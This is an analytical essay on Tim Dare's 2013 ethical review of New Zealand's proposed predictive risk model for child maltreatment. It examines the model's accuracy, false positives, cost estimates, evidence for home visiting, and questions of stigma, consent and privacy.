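# Tim Dare's ethical review of New Zealand's predictive risk model for child maltreatment

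## The proposed model and what the review was asked to decide

Tim Dare's *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment* is an ethical review of a computer model that would have scored young New Zealand children for their risk of abuse or neglect. Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, completed it on 25 September 2013 for the Ministry of Social Development (MSD), which had also commissioned the model. At the time, MSD ran both the benefit system and the child protection agency, Child, Youth and Family. MSD's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling* describes Dare as a recent chair of the Health Research Council Ethics Committee.

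Dare judged the use of the model ethically justified provided that 17 recommendations were addressed. He found that scoring children in this way raises significant ethical concerns, but that careful implementation can reduce many of them and the possible benefits plausibly outweigh the rest. Among other things, he wanted families to take part voluntarily, only senior and experienced staff to see the model's output, and existing services for all families to continue.

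A predictive risk model (PRM) is an algorithm that uses existing administrative records to estimate the probability of a future event. Health services in England and Auckland already used such models to find patients likely to return to hospital. The proposed model would estimate a child's probability of having a maltreatment finding by age five. A finding is an official record that a social worker has substantiated neglect or emotional, physical or sexual abuse. Much maltreatment never comes to official notice, so findings only partly measure the harm that MSD wanted to prevent.

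### How the model worked

The economist Rhema Vaithianathan led the team that built the model. Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues (2012), in *Vulnerable Children*, used records that MSD had linked across the benefit and child protection systems and stripped of identifying details. They studied children born between January 2003 and June 2006 whose families had begun a period on a main welfare benefit, called a benefit spell, before the child turned two. The data included 57,986 such children and 103,397 spells. These children were roughly a quarter of all those born in the period. Dare puts the share at about a third, but that is the share for the whole group from which MSD drew the researchers' 80% sample.

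From these records the team built 224 variables that might help to predict a finding. *Children in the Public Benefit System at Risk of Maltreatment* (Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues, 2013), a later journal article on the same model, reports that nearly 45% of the variables concerned the main caregiver, 37% the caregiver's partner and the rest the child. The variables included the caregiver's age at the birth, the share of the previous two years the caregiver spent on unemployment benefit, whether the partner had a criminal record, and earlier findings about other children. The team left out ethnicity because of concerns about racial stereotyping, and also reported that it had very little influence on the model's performance.

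The statistical method was probit regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Each variable x has a weight b. The weighted values add up to a single number, which the formula converts into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(finding by age five) = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₃₂x₁₃₂)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of the number in brackets. The procedure was also "stepwise", meaning that the software started with all 224 variables and discarded those that were perfectly correlated or that failed a test of statistical significance, until 132 remained.

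That test relies on a p-value, which measures how easily chance alone could produce an association as strong as the one in the data. Vaithianathan and colleagues give the cut-off as 0.02 in their 2012 report but as 0.20, a far more lenient standard, in their 2013 article. The second figure is probably right, because they also defend it in the article, arguing that a strict cut-off may throw out useful predictors when predictors overlap heavily, as these do. With either cut-off, the researchers wanted the variables that best separated high-risk spells from low-risk ones, so the variables they kept are not a list of causes. They also warned that a slightly different selection procedure might have kept a different set.

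The team fitted the model's weights on a random 70% of the data and tested its predictions on the remaining 30%. Testing on separate cases helps detect whether a model with so many variables has been fitted to chance patterns in the data used to build it.

The model produced a score for each spell, and a child could have several. A new spell began when a family started or returned to a benefit, when it changed benefit type, or when the caregivers changed, for instance because a new partner moved in. Each score used updated records, so a child's estimated risk could rise or fall. The bioethicist Justin Oakley (2013), in *Referee report on Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment*, thought this feature was important because it gives services a chance to approach a family when its circumstances change. Rescoring would have made less difference than this suggests for most children, since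 about 56% had only one spell before age two and about 61% started their first spell at or before birth.

### What the scores could and could not predict

The team estimated that 5.4% of all New Zealand children in the cohort had a maltreatment finding by age five. The rate was about 13% among children who had been on a benefit before age two and 1.4% among those who had never been on one. Of all the children with a finding, 83% had been on a benefit before age two, so the benefit system seemed a workable place to look for children at risk, although the other 17% would never have received a score.

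The researchers summarised the model's accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), a measure of how well a model ranks cases by risk. Here, the AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen spell that ended in a finding than to a randomly chosen spell that did not. Coin-tossing would score 50% and a perfect model 100%. This model scored 76%, which the researchers described as "fair, approaching good". *Governing by Algorithm* (Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, 2021), a teaching case on the episode, places the result about halfway between chance and perfect.

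Vaithianathan and colleagues sorted the spells by risk score and divided them into ten equal bands, or deciles, with decile 10 the riskiest. They then placed each child in the decile of their first spell and calculated the share in each decile who had a finding by age five. The share was 1.7% in decile 1, 8.9% in decile 5, 19.5% in decile 8, 28.5% in decile 9 and 47.8% in decile 10.

The rate rises slowly through most of the deciles and then jumps. A child in decile 10 was more than 25 times as likely to have a finding as a child in decile 1, but slightly more than half of the children in decile 10 had none. Because the deciles divide benefit spells, and high-risk children tended to have several, only about 7% of the children on benefits were in decile 10 at their first spell. Dare attributes the decile results to the 30% validation sample, whereas the 2013 article describes them as results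 for the full sample, which includes the records used to build the model. Including those records would make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, though the effect is likely to be small with this many records.

An AUC does not show how often the model would be right when it flags a child, which matters a good deal for an ethical review. That depends on the threshold, the score above which a child is "flagged" and the family would be offered help. The capture rate, or sensitivity, is the percentage of all children with a finding whom the model flags. The false positive share is the percentage of flagged children who have no finding by age five. Dare calls this share the "false positive rate", but statisticians use that term for the percentage of children *without* a finding whom the model flags. The two percentages can differ greatly when an event is uncommon. Lowering the threshold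 raises the capture rate, but it also flags more children who would never have had a finding.

Among the children on benefits, 9.4% had a finding of emotional abuse by age five and only 1.7% had one of physical or sexual abuse. *The White Paper for Vulnerable Children, Volume I* (New Zealand Government, 2012) explains that emotional abuse often means a child has witnessed violence in the family. When Vaithianathan and colleagues built separate models for each type of maltreatment, the one for physical or sexual abuse, which people tend to have in mind when they hear "child abuse", was the least accurate, with an AUC of 68% compared with 79% for neglect.

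### From research project to government policy

In 2011 the Government published a Green Paper in which, according to Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, ministers argued that about 15% of children were vulnerable and that help was reaching them too late. MSD commissioned the Auckland team to find out whether administrative records could identify such children sooner. The team delivered its report in September 2012, and a month later the model was part of national policy.

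In *The White Paper for Vulnerable Children, Volume II* (2012), the New Zealand Government called the early results "highly encouraging" and committed to developing and trialling a model of this type, subject to a feasibility study and pilot trials. If a child's score crossed a threshold, the child's details would go to a local Children's Team, a group of professionals from several services, which would make its own full assessment. The Government acknowledged that the tool might undermine the judgement of frontline staff, stigmatise parents as potential abusers, or score families without their knowledge.

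The New Zealand Government was more confident in the shorter first volume, written for the general public. It wrote that the system could already identify between 20,000 and 30,000 vulnerable children and families, and that early indications were that it would wrongly flag fewer children and miss fewer at risk than current practice did. The 2012 research report does not support the claim about errors, because the team tested the model against later findings and did not compare it with referrals by social workers, doctors or teachers. Current practice did leave room for improvement. In the year to June 2012, Child, Youth and Family received 152,800 notifications of concern and recorded about 21,500 findings. But most notifications follow from something someone has seen or heard, while the model would score children about whom nobody had raised any concern, so the two sets of errors are hard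 to compare directly.

The ethical review arose from the research report, in which Vaithianathan and colleagues wrote that a full ethical evaluation was necessary before anyone used the model, and that agencies would need an ethical framework for responding to the scores. They also listed Dare on the project team, under the heading "Ethics", so he was reviewing a proposal he had helped to prepare. In his introduction, Dare refers to the model's developers as "a cross-university team of researchers" without mentioning that he belonged to the team. MSD sent the review to outside referees, which partly addresses the concern about independence.

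The 2012 report had a three-page ethics section, which opened with the view that the issues were not an "insurmountable barrier". Dare's later review reaches much the same conclusion at greater length. Both cover stigma, privacy, voluntary engagement and the difference between risk and actual wrongdoing. Dare's additions include a defence of targeted over universal services, a test against the standards for ethical screening programmes, and a discussion of how to share scarce resources.

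However, two proposals from the short section have no counterpart among the 17 recommendations. The 2012 team suggested supporting families to understand and appeal a risk assessment, reasoning that an agency using the scores acts rather like a judge. The team also wanted an ethical evaluation of which predictor variables to leave out of the algorithm. Both proposals would have given outsiders some influence over the model itself, whereas the 2013 recommendations mostly concern what staff do once a score exists.

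### What the review assumes and how it weighs the rest

Dare accepts the team's claims about the model's accuracy without re-examining them. David Archard (2013), in a referee's report on *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment*, thought it proper for Dare to do this and to assume that early intervention generally works. He granted that the model's moral drawbacks would matter more if either assumption failed, but thought the assumptions harmless because the drawbacks were not serious. That inference is too quick, because if the help on offer prevented very little maltreatment, even modest burdens on families could outweigh the benefit.

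The review offers no legal assessment and leaves most decisions about implementation open. When Dare wrote, nobody had settled which agency would receive the scores, whether staff would see numbers or only lists of names, what help families would be offered, or how much funding that help would have. He makes suggestions on several of these points but acknowledges that the answers will greatly affect the ethics. In a second referee's report on *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment*, Downie argued that people with ethical expertise should stay involved while MSD makes these decisions, because the scheme's acceptability depends so much on whether MSD follows the recommendations. Downie also recommended that someone check compliance five years after the start.

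Dare compares the model with existing practice. He points out that child protection agencies have existed since at least the 1870s, and that every approach they have tried has missed some children, intruded on harmless families, stigmatised people and demoralised staff. It would be unfair to reject a model for faults that existing practice shares. Downie singled out this framing for praise, and it does guard against holding a new tool to a standard that nothing meets.

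Dare recommends keeping current referral routes and universal services alongside the model. The model would therefore add to existing practice, with all its drawbacks, rather than replace it. The fair comparison is between present arrangements and those same arrangements plus either the model or some other use of the same money. The failings of social workers' judgement count in the model's favour only to the extent that the model makes up for them.

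The remaining choice of method is how to treat rights. Dare argues that rights alone cannot settle the matter, because several apply and they conflict. A child has a right to protection, which New Zealand accepted when it ratified the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1993. Parents have a right to privacy, and finding out what is happening in a home may infringe it. Many philosophers treat a right as a "trump", Ronald Dworkin's word for a claim that defeats appeals to the general good, but putting rights first in this way would not resolve a conflict between them. Dare concludes that a reviewer has to be a pluralist, giving appropriate weight to rights, consequences, professional duties and the interests of the wider community, without letting any one kind of consideration automatically override the others.

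This is a good answer to anyone who expects a single right to end the discussion, but it proves less than Dare takes from it. If rights conflict, somebody must weigh one against another, but it doesn't follow that efficiency or overall welfare should be weighed alongside them. A critic could first weigh the child's protection against the parents' privacy, and consider other interests only if that didn't settle the question. Archard described the review as broadly consequentialist, meaning that it judges mainly by outcomes, and expected some moral theorists to remain unpersuaded. He also doubted that the consequentialist approach made much difference in this case, because even someone who treated rights as absolute would struggle to name one that ruled out the proposal.

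## Expected benefits, false positives and the test of ethical screening

Dare argues mainly from outcomes. He reasons that if the scores identify children at risk early enough, and if effective help exists, the model could spare some children serious harm and direct scarce money to the families who most need it. He weighs these benefits against the model's mistakes and the burdens those mistakes place on families. He also has to show that the state should single out families at all.

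### Targeted and universal services

Some early critics thought that the government should help every family rather than select a few. New Zealand already has a universal service, Well Child/Tamariki Ora, in which nurses and community health workers offer each child 12 health checks before age five. Dare considers it too light to prevent much maltreatment, since every family can already use it and the problem persists. If the visits became more intensive, parents might see the nurse as a kind of police officer and stay away. Most of the extra money would also go to families at no raised risk, because only about 5.4% of children have a finding of maltreatment by age five. Dare adds that even if the government could afford to intervene intensively in every home, doing so would arguably be wrong, since most homes do not need it. Recommendation 1 is therefore to offer intensive preventive help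 to children identified as at high risk.

The persistence of maltreatment is weak evidence against light services, because nobody knows how much there would be without them. A later American trial gives some reason to think they can work. According to JTG Foundation's *Nurse home visiting program reduces child maltreatment and emergency care usage*, researchers randomly assigned all children born in Durham County, North Carolina, over 18 months to a programme called Family Connects or to usual care. Nurses visited one to three times in the first month and linked each family to services that fitted its needs. By age five, maltreatment investigations were a third lower in the Family Connects group. Investigations do not always confirm maltreatment, and the trial covered only one county, but the programme was brief and open to everyone.

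Dare's arguments also fit health visiting better than reducing poverty, the other universal measure that critics had in mind. Child Poverty Action Group's *Child abuse*, a 2013 review of 25 years of research, found an association between poverty and higher rates of maltreatment, and criticised the government for neglecting it. Raising a family's income doesn't involve sending a nurse into the home, so it avoids the worries about trust and needless intrusion. The remaining questions are how much it costs and whether low income causes maltreatment or merely accompanies it. *Welfare and tax settings research brief*, from Oranga Tamariki, New Zealand's present child protection agency, concludes that policies that raise incomes are likely to help children if the link is at least partly causal.

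Dare and two other members of the model's project team addressed this question in 2014. They accepted that reducing poverty might somewhat reduce maltreatment, but pointed to fiscal and political barriers and thought it prudent to consider other responses as well. Their argument supports using the model alongside a policy on poverty, but it doesn't show that the model is the better use of the money.

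Another objection is that targeting would neglect families at lower risk, some of whom would then become high-risk because they didn't get early help. Dare accepts that this would be a serious problem if it happened. In Recommendation 12, he responds that MSD should use the model to add intensive help for high-risk families and leave existing universal services in place. He also suggests that better targeting might free resources for other work. Archard (2013), in *Referee's Report*, found the review "a little ambiguous" here, because new money and possible future savings are different ways to pay for a service. If MSD had to fund the intensive help from its existing budget, the objection would still apply.

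The two approaches can also be combined. In a joint talk with Dare and Vaithianathan, announced by husITa, the social work researcher Irene de Haan placed the model within "proportionate universalism", the idea that everyone should get some help and people in greater need should get more.

### Counting the mistakes

To illustrate the model's use, Vaithianathan and colleagues supposed that MSD would offer help to every child whose first benefit spell fell in decile 9 or 10. About 20,000 children under two start a first spell each year. The counts and capture rates below come from the 2012 report. The other percentages are newly calculated from its figures, except the false positive shares of 63% and 52%, which Dare also gives.

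| Deciles flagged | Children flagged per year | Later finding | No finding | False positive share | Share of all scored children without a finding whom the model flags | Capture rate, all New Zealand children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 5,398 | 1,624 | 3,773 | 70% | 22% | 49% |
| 9 and 10 | 3,284 | 1,211 | 2,073 | 63% | 12% | 37% |
| 10 only | 1,425 | 681 | 744 | 52% | 4% | 21% |

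The "false positive rate" of 63% in Dare's review is the false positive share, the proportion of flagged children who had no finding (2,073 of 3,284). Statisticians use the term for the proportion of children without a finding who were flagged. The 1,211 correctly flagged children are 44% of all scored children with a finding, so about 2,750 children had a finding and about 17,250 did not. The model flagged 2,073 of those 17,250, or about 12%.

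Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A nurse about to visit a flagged family needs the 63%, because it means nearly two in three such families would have had no finding by age five. A parent on a benefit whose child will never have a finding might care more about the 12%, which is the chance that the model flags the child anyway. Dare's terminology does not consistently distinguish the two. In a footnote he writes that the false positive rate reaches 100% when the threshold is low enough. This is true of the statistician's rate, which is the 12% here, but the share of flagged children with no finding would then be about 86%.

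The capture rate of 37% means that the model would miss 63% of all New Zealand children with a finding. The share of flagged children who are false positives is also 63%, but only because the number of flagged children happens to be close to the number of children with a finding nationally, so 1,211 is about 37% of each. Of the missed 63%, 17 percentage points are children who were never on a benefit before age two and so had no score. The other 46 points are children whom the model scored but ranked too low to flag.

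Recommendation 2, to include as many New Zealand children as possible in the databases, would mostly help with the unscored group. MSD was already studying a model based on birth registrations, which would cover 94% of children born in the country. *Downie Review* urged great caution about this recommendation on privacy grounds. Recommendation 3 covers both groups by keeping the existing routes through which health and social service staff refer children.

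Flagging decile 10 alone would reduce the false positives from 2,073 to 744 but miss another 530 children with later findings. Dare is sensibly wary of committing to particular deciles, since the best cut-off might be higher or lower, and he prefers to speak of children at "high risk". But his conclusion that the benefits plausibly outweigh the burdens relies on the figures for deciles 9 and 10, and a different cut-off would change both the benefits and the burdens.

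### What follows a mistake

Dare argues that the harm of a false positive depends largely on what happens next. A family that receives an optional offer of help loses much less than a family that faces an investigation. His Recommendation 4 is to look for ways to limit the consequences. He wants experienced staff to use their own judgement about how to respond, to know that the model miscategorises families, and to be trained against confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only evidence that fits what one already believes. Other measures, such as making the help voluntary and reducing stigma, serve the same purpose. Downie called it "critical" that MSD take these steps.

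Schwartz (2013), in *Final External Peer Review*, applied similar reasoning to the later model based on birth records. He thought it too inaccurate to justify coercive services but accurate enough to find families who might benefit from support.

Oakley went further and suggested that the greater harms prevented in other families could outweigh the distress of wrongly flagged parents. He compared these parents with people who wait anxiously for bowel cancer screening results, turn out to be healthy and do not want the programme abolished. The comparison is imperfect because people who accept bowel screening are protecting themselves, while wrongly flagged parents did not ask to be scored and bear a burden for the sake of other people's children.

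Some false positives may still benefit from the help. Dare points out that a high score usually indicates a family in need, and that slightly more than half of the children in decile 10 have a finding of maltreatment by age seven. In *Another Pandora's box*, de Haan and Connolly (2014) likewise observe that the model identifies families who may well benefit from support even though they are not heading towards maltreatment.

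But this weakens one of Dare's arguments against universal services. If intensive help is good for families who would never have had a finding, offering it to everyone would not wrong them. If it is a burden, the 2,073 false positives a year count more heavily against the model. Dare could reply that an offer of help is a small burden, worth imposing only where the chance of benefit is high. The case against universal help would then rest mainly on its cost.

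An ineffective service could also leave a family worse off, rather than just wasting a visit. Fluke and Wulczyn (2013), in *Peer And Statistical Review Of The Report*, another review of the later model, found it "unclear and troubling" whether MSD had services that would reduce the risk. They asked what would happen if a family received an ineffective service and staff then recorded that the family had "failed" to respond, and whether that might become a reason to remove the child.

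### The screening principles and the PSA comparison

In 1968 the World Health Organization published ten principles by Wilson and Jungner that a medical screening programme should meet. Dare uses a version that Lewis and colleagues adapted for predictive risk models. He treats meeting all the principles as necessary, but not sufficient, for a programme to be ethical.

Dare thinks the model comfortably meets most of the criteria for ethical screening. Maltreatment is an important problem, the model predicts it with reasonable accuracy, and scoring would continue over time. Screening also has to leave enough time to act between the score and the event, and the 2012 figures support his view that it does. Nearly three-quarters of the children who reached the top two deciles did so at birth, and the median time from reaching them to a first finding was about two and a half years.

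Dare judges some of the other principles generously. One requires that the organisation offering help understand how maltreatment develops. Dare cites the many variables that the model links to maltreatment, though he concedes that the model does not identify causes. Another requires an agreed policy on whom to help, which did not yet exist. A third requires the cost to be reasonable. Dare finds "a good economic case", but Vaithianathan and colleagues called their costing a "back of the envelope" illustration and not a serious business case. Dare leaves three principles partly open: public acceptance, services' capacity to respond, and the existence of an effective intervention.

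Dare uses the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test for prostate cancer to show that the WHO principles are not sufficient. The director of a large European trial wrote that the programme had used the principles as its benchmark, yet many medical organisations came to advise against routine PSA screening. Dare argues that the model compares well with the test. About 75% of men whose PSA level reaches the usual cut-off for a biopsy do not have cancer, while the comparable figure for the model is 63%. The AUC is 67% for the PSA test and 76% for the model. A biopsy is also invasive and often unpleasant, and he sees no reason to expect comparable harm from an offer of family support.

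The comparison of 63% with 75% shows little about accuracy, because a false positive share depends on the threshold and on how common the condition is. For example, the model's share rises to 70% if decile 8 is included. Dare presents the AUC as another way to express the same rates, but it measures ranking across all thresholds. The AUC is the fairer comparison and favours the model, although the two tools predict very different things.

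False positives were only part of the problem with PSA screening. Dare cites an American estimate that if 1,000 men are tested regularly for ten years, 100 to 120 will have a biopsy after a false positive. Another 110 will be diagnosed with cancer, and about 50 of these will suffer complications from treatment, while screening will prevent at most one death. Much of the harm therefore fell on men who did have cancer, often a slow-growing kind that would never have hurt them. Reducing false positives would not have solved this problem, because the treatment did so little good relative to the harm it caused.

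A biopsy also shows whether a man has cancer now. Dare acknowledges that the model has no equivalent test, because it predicts maltreatment that has not happened. He suggests that screening for heart disease risk is a closer parallel, and that a professional's assessment can partly take the place of a diagnosis. An assessment can correct a score based on outdated records, but it can't prove that a family will never maltreat a child, so a wrongly flagged family has no sure way to clear itself.

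### Why an effective service must exist

Wilson and Jungner thought the requirement for an effective treatment was perhaps the most important of their ten criteria. Dare distinguishes two possible reasons for it. One is that anyone who learns that a child is at risk has a duty to help, so an agency should not look for needs it cannot meet. Dare finds this an unconvincing argument against screening. Nobody is obliged to do the impossible. A child in danger is no worse off because an official knows about it, so on this reading the requirement would mainly protect the consciences of would-be helpers. Knowing about unmet needs may even lead a government to develop better services.

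The other reason, which Dare prefers, is that screening itself can harm people. It may worry them, intrude on their privacy or lead to burdensome treatment, and nobody should impose such harms without a compensating benefit. On this view, screening can be justified without a cure if the service reduces the risk and does enough good to outweigh the burdens of screening. Dare would count benefits to wrongly flagged families as part of that good.

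The second reading is the better one, but it asks for more evidence than Dare has. He lists several programmes, with cautions about each:

- **Nurse Family Partnership**, an American home-visiting programme for low-income first-time mothers, reduced substantiated reports of maltreatment, but researchers could test this at only one of its three trial sites.
- **Early Start**, a New Zealand home-visiting programme, reduced harsh punishment and contact with Child, Youth and Family as parents reported them. The agency's own records showed no difference.
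- **Triple P**, a parenting programme offered across whole American counties, held maltreatment steady while it rose in the comparison counties. Its effect on higher-risk families still needed study.

Dare also cites reviews that found better evidence for improvements in parenting and the home than for reductions in maltreatment, and concludes that this is arguably enough. Early Start deserves more weight than he gives it, because it was a local programme and the model predicts findings drawn from the agency's records. Wider benefits are also an awkward defence of this model. If a service mainly improves parenting or child development, MSD should choose families by their need for that help rather than by their predicted risk of a maltreatment finding. Dare himself says that benefits unrelated to a programme's stated aim should not justify it.

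### The estimate of 280 cases prevented

Dare repeats an estimate from the 2012 report that the model could help prevent 280 cases of maltreatment. The calculation starts with the 3,284 children in deciles 9 and 10 and assumes that half of the families accept help:

3,284 × 50% = 1,642 children

1,642 × 37% ≈ 606 expected findings

606 × 46% ≈ 280 findings averted

Dare describes this as 280 cases "for every two years" of the programme. In the 2012 report, however, the figure is for one year's intake of children, each visited for two years, so a continuing programme would avert about 280 cases from each year's intake. That is roughly one in twelve of all maltreatment findings among New Zealand children born in a given year. The 50% acceptance rate is an assumption, and Oakley asked what research showed about how many such families would accept.

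At $8,210 per child, the programme would cost about $13.5 million for each intake, or $48,000 per case averted. For decile 10 alone, the report gives $32,000 per case, which Dare repeats, but the table behind this figure appears to contain an error. Of 341 expected findings, it lists 184 as averted and 157 as remaining, but a 46% reduction would avert 157 and leave 184. Swapping the two numbers raises the cost to about $37,000 per case.

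The $8,210 covers only the salary of a nurse who makes weekly visits for two years. On the report's assumptions about working time, each nurse could make 950 visits a year, so the programme would need about 90 nurses for one intake and 180 once two intakes overlapped. These figures give some idea of what would be involved in Recommendation 13, which asks MSD to manage resources and workloads so that services can respond to the risks they identify. Dare was concerned about Britain's experience with a policy of referring most domestic violence cases involving children, where the volume of referrals risked obscuring the most serious cases.

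The 46%, which matters more than any of these details, comes from a trial of the Nurse Family Partnership in Elmira, New York. *Long-term effects of home visitation on maternal life course and child abuse* (Olds, Eckenrode and colleagues, 1997) reports the results after 15 years. Mothers whom nurses visited during pregnancy and infancy were identified as perpetrators in an average of 0.29 verified reports, against 0.54 in the comparison group. These figures are average numbers of reports per mother, one mother can have several, and they cover 15 years rather than five, but Vaithianathan and colleagues read them as a fall in the risk of maltreatment "from 54% to 29%".

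HomVEE, a US government review of home-visiting research, gives the study its highest rating for design. It also notes that the comparison involved 245 mothers in and around one small city, and that the programme's developer co-wrote the study. The programme took only first-time mothers and began in pregnancy, but many of the children the model would flag have older siblings. The model's predictors included earlier findings about other children in the family.

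Later trials have been less encouraging. Robling, Lugg-Widger and colleagues (2022), in *Nurse-led home-visitation programme for first-time mothers in reducing maltreatment*, followed the children of about 1,500 teenage mothers in England until age seven. Nurses had offered half of the mothers up to 64 visits. The two groups did not differ on any measure of maltreatment, including how many children social services registered as "in need" (odds ratio 0.98, where 1 means no difference; 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.31). That interval is consistent with a modest benefit, but not with one close to 46%. Children in the visited group did slightly better on school readiness and reading.

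The comparison group in England already received home visits from public health nurses, which may have reduced how much the programme could add. But New Zealand also has a universal nursing service, so England in the 2010s is probably a better guide than Elmira in the late 1970s.

Some of the evidence is positive. *The Effect of VoorZorg, the Dutch Nurse-Family Partnership, on Child Maltreatment* (Mejdoubi, van den Heijkant and colleagues, 2015) studied 460 disadvantaged women and, according to Robling and colleagues, found fewer reports to child protection agencies by age three. The largest of these trials enrolled 5,670 low-income pregnant people in South Carolina. Contemporary Pediatrics (2025) reported that the programme did not reduce the trial's main outcome, a combined measure of child deaths, major injuries and concerns about abuse or neglect in the first two years. Two years may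 be too soon to judge, since the benefits in earlier American trials appeared mainly after age four, but the model predicts maltreatment findings only up to age five.

Vaithianathan and colleagues also considered a service that reduces maltreatment by only 10%, and calculated that 27 families would have to take part to prevent one finding. Neither they nor Dare calculated the annual totals for this service. With the same 606 expected findings, it would prevent about 61 instead of 280, at about $222,000 each, and 2,073 children would still be wrongly flagged.

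## Stigma, consent, privacy and the proposed safeguards

The model would wrongly flag about 2,000 children a year, and how much that matters depends on the burdens a high score places on their families. Dare regards stigma as a particularly pressing burden. He also discusses the loss of privacy and the use of people's records without their consent. Of his 17 recommendations, 11 aim mainly to limit burdens like these.

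### Stigma

Most people accept that someone who has done wrong should bear some burden for it. Dare finds it much harder to justify burdening people because they belong to a high-risk group, when they may never do anything wrong themselves.

Stigma often rests on a mistake. Dare gives the example of HIV. Many people shun those who have the virus because they misunderstand how it spreads. This treatment is unjust, and being based on a mistake doesn't make it easier to bear. Dare therefore argues that officials must count the harm of stigma even when they think the prejudice behind it is baseless, and even though other people inflict it. So MSD could not defend the model by saying that a score is only a probability and that anyone who reads it as an accusation has misunderstood it.

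Much of this burden would fall on families on benefits, and Dare cites a poll that identified benefit recipients as the group facing the most discrimination in New Zealand. Scoring every newborn would not remove the problem. *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* (2014), MSD's study of such a model, reports that 92% of the 3,000 highest-scoring children had a parent or caregiver on a benefit, compared with 79% of children who had a maltreatment finding by age two. The scores would therefore have made the link between benefits and maltreatment look stronger than it is in the official records.

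Stigma could also make maltreatment more likely for some of the children MSD wanted to protect. People with HIV sometimes avoid testing and treatment because they fear how others will react, and Dare thinks the model might likewise put families under more pressure and isolate them further.

One of Dare's remedies is to avoid words that suggest wrongdoing. He cites a European review's view that it is unethical to label families "high-risk" using fairly inaccurate tools, but acceptable to call them "high priority for services". Downie also preferred the second label, but warned that many people would read it as "high risk" anyway. She compared it with schools that name ability groups after birds, where every child knows which birds are the high achievers. MSD's feasibility study supports her warning, as its title refers to children who are "high priority for preventive services" and its opening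 sentence to children "at high risk of maltreatment".

Downie wanted deeper education against stigma alongside the new label. Such education may also have limits. Dare notes that prejudice such as racism often comes from unreflective emotion, which education cannot easily correct.

Dare also wants staff to treat high-risk families as much like other families as possible, at least outwardly. Downie asked for examples of help that would not mark a family as high-risk, but the final review includes none. Such examples may be hard to find, since neighbours and relatives would probably notice weekly visits from a nurse.

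Finally, Dare hopes that MSD can help journalists to report the model accurately. Archard was doubtful, because newspapers publish stories that appeal to their readers and child abuse is a sensational subject. Downie thought it unwise to rely on the media and wanted MSD to start this work before it introduced the model.

### Burdens before any wrongdoing

Dare does not think these burdens rule the model out, because a state may sometimes act before anyone has done wrong. He draws on the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who held that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. This "harm principle" covers prevention as well as punishment. But Mill thought governments were much more likely to abuse powers to prevent offences than powers to punish them, because almost any freedom could make some offence easier to commit.

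Dare concludes that a government may act early against a serious threat but must use the least intrusive means that will work. If an offer of help reduces the risk, the government should not compel anyone to accept it. He adds that officials always have to act on uncertain predictions, and that refusing to act without certainty may itself be unethical.

Archard pointed out two differences between Mill's cases and this one. First, Mill was asking when society may coerce people, whereas the model would lead to an offer that a family could refuse. Second, Mill's principle plausibly covers conduct that is dangerous in itself, such as building a bomb at home or speeding, but the model picks out members of a group in which some unknown people will cause harm.

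The first difference makes the offer of help easier to defend, but not the scoring, which families could not refuse. The second is more awkward for Dare because a parent with a high score may not be doing anything dangerous, so Mill's permission to prevent harm does not straightforwardly apply. Dare can mainly draw on Mill for the restriction to the least intrusive means.

Oakley used a more everyday example, insurance premiums, to argue that burdens on people who have done nothing wrong can be acceptable. Drivers under 25 pay more, even for cover that the government makes compulsory, although a particular driver may never cause an accident. The public does not necessarily think this unfair. The comparison shows that it isn't always wrong to charge people for the average risk of their group. But a higher premium is a known sum and carries little shame. Dare contrasts difficulty in getting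 insurance, a fairly straightforward burden, with the more complex burdens of stigma.

### Why the help should be voluntary

Recommendation 11 is that families should be free to refuse, and Dare's reasons are partly practical. In most research, people resist treatment more when they are compelled to attend. The exceptions, which include some programmes for abusive parents, mainly involve court orders. Many flagged families would have no current contact with services, perhaps because the child was too old for a visiting nurse and too young for school, so it is unclear how anyone would enforce attendance.

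Compulsion can also drive families away. Dare recalls a three-year-old boy whose parents took him into hiding to stop doctors treating his cancer. A hospital later cited that case as a reason not to seek a court order for a 13-year-old, who died. Compulsion would fall disproportionately on minorities, who are over-represented in the benefit system.

The main moral reason concerns due process. A court can restrict people's liberty after establishing that they broke a legal standard, and they first have a chance to hear the case against them and answer it in public. Families would have no such hearing before receiving a score. In decile 10, 48% of children have a finding by age five, which may seem close to the civil courts' "balance of probabilities" test, sometimes expressed as more than 50%. Dare rejects the comparison because the civil test applies to whether a wrong has already occurred.

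The share of flagged children with a finding of maltreatment rises from 48% to more than 50% by age seven, but Dare's argument does not depend on the size of that share. The score is a prediction, and when it first appears nobody has proved anything about the parents. That would be true even if 90% of flagged children later had a finding. The model also doesn't predict who will be responsible for the maltreatment. If the finding is that a child has seen violence at home, the parent whom the nurse visits may be the victim of that violence.

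Dare says little about how to keep the offer voluntary in practice. A parent who received a benefit from the same ministry might reasonably fear that refusing would affect the family's income or prompt an investigation. None of the 17 recommendations covers what staff should do or record when a family declines. Without such a rule, staff who know a family has a high score could treat a refusal as another warning sign.

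### Privacy and confidentiality

Dare distinguishes confidentiality from privacy, which people often confuse. Confidentiality concerns information, as when a doctor must not pass on a patient's records without consent. Privacy, in his sense, concerns intrusion into someone's private life. A person who peers into a bedroom, for example, invades the occupant's privacy even if he never tells anyone what he saw.

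Confidentiality and privacy need different safeguards. Limits on who sees a score protect confidentiality, but Dare acknowledges that neither these limits nor a gentler form of help would remedy an intrusion on privacy, because the intrusion itself is wrong. He still concludes that the steps he proposes elsewhere can meet the concern about privacy. This doesn't follow, because many of those steps are the same limits and gentler forms of help.

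His better argument is that privacy has limits. Feminist critics have pointed out that a strong division between public and private life has helped to hide domestic abuse. Dare infers that the state may monitor family life, and even interfere in it, when necessary to protect vulnerable people.

Oakley suggested distinguishing between restricting privacy and violating it. If a hospital gives its only intensive-care bed to the patient who will benefit far more, it restricts the other patient's autonomy but does not violate it. Similarly, child protection staff would violate a family's privacy only if they restricted it without justification. The distinction clarifies the problem, but MSD would still have to justify restricting families' privacy.

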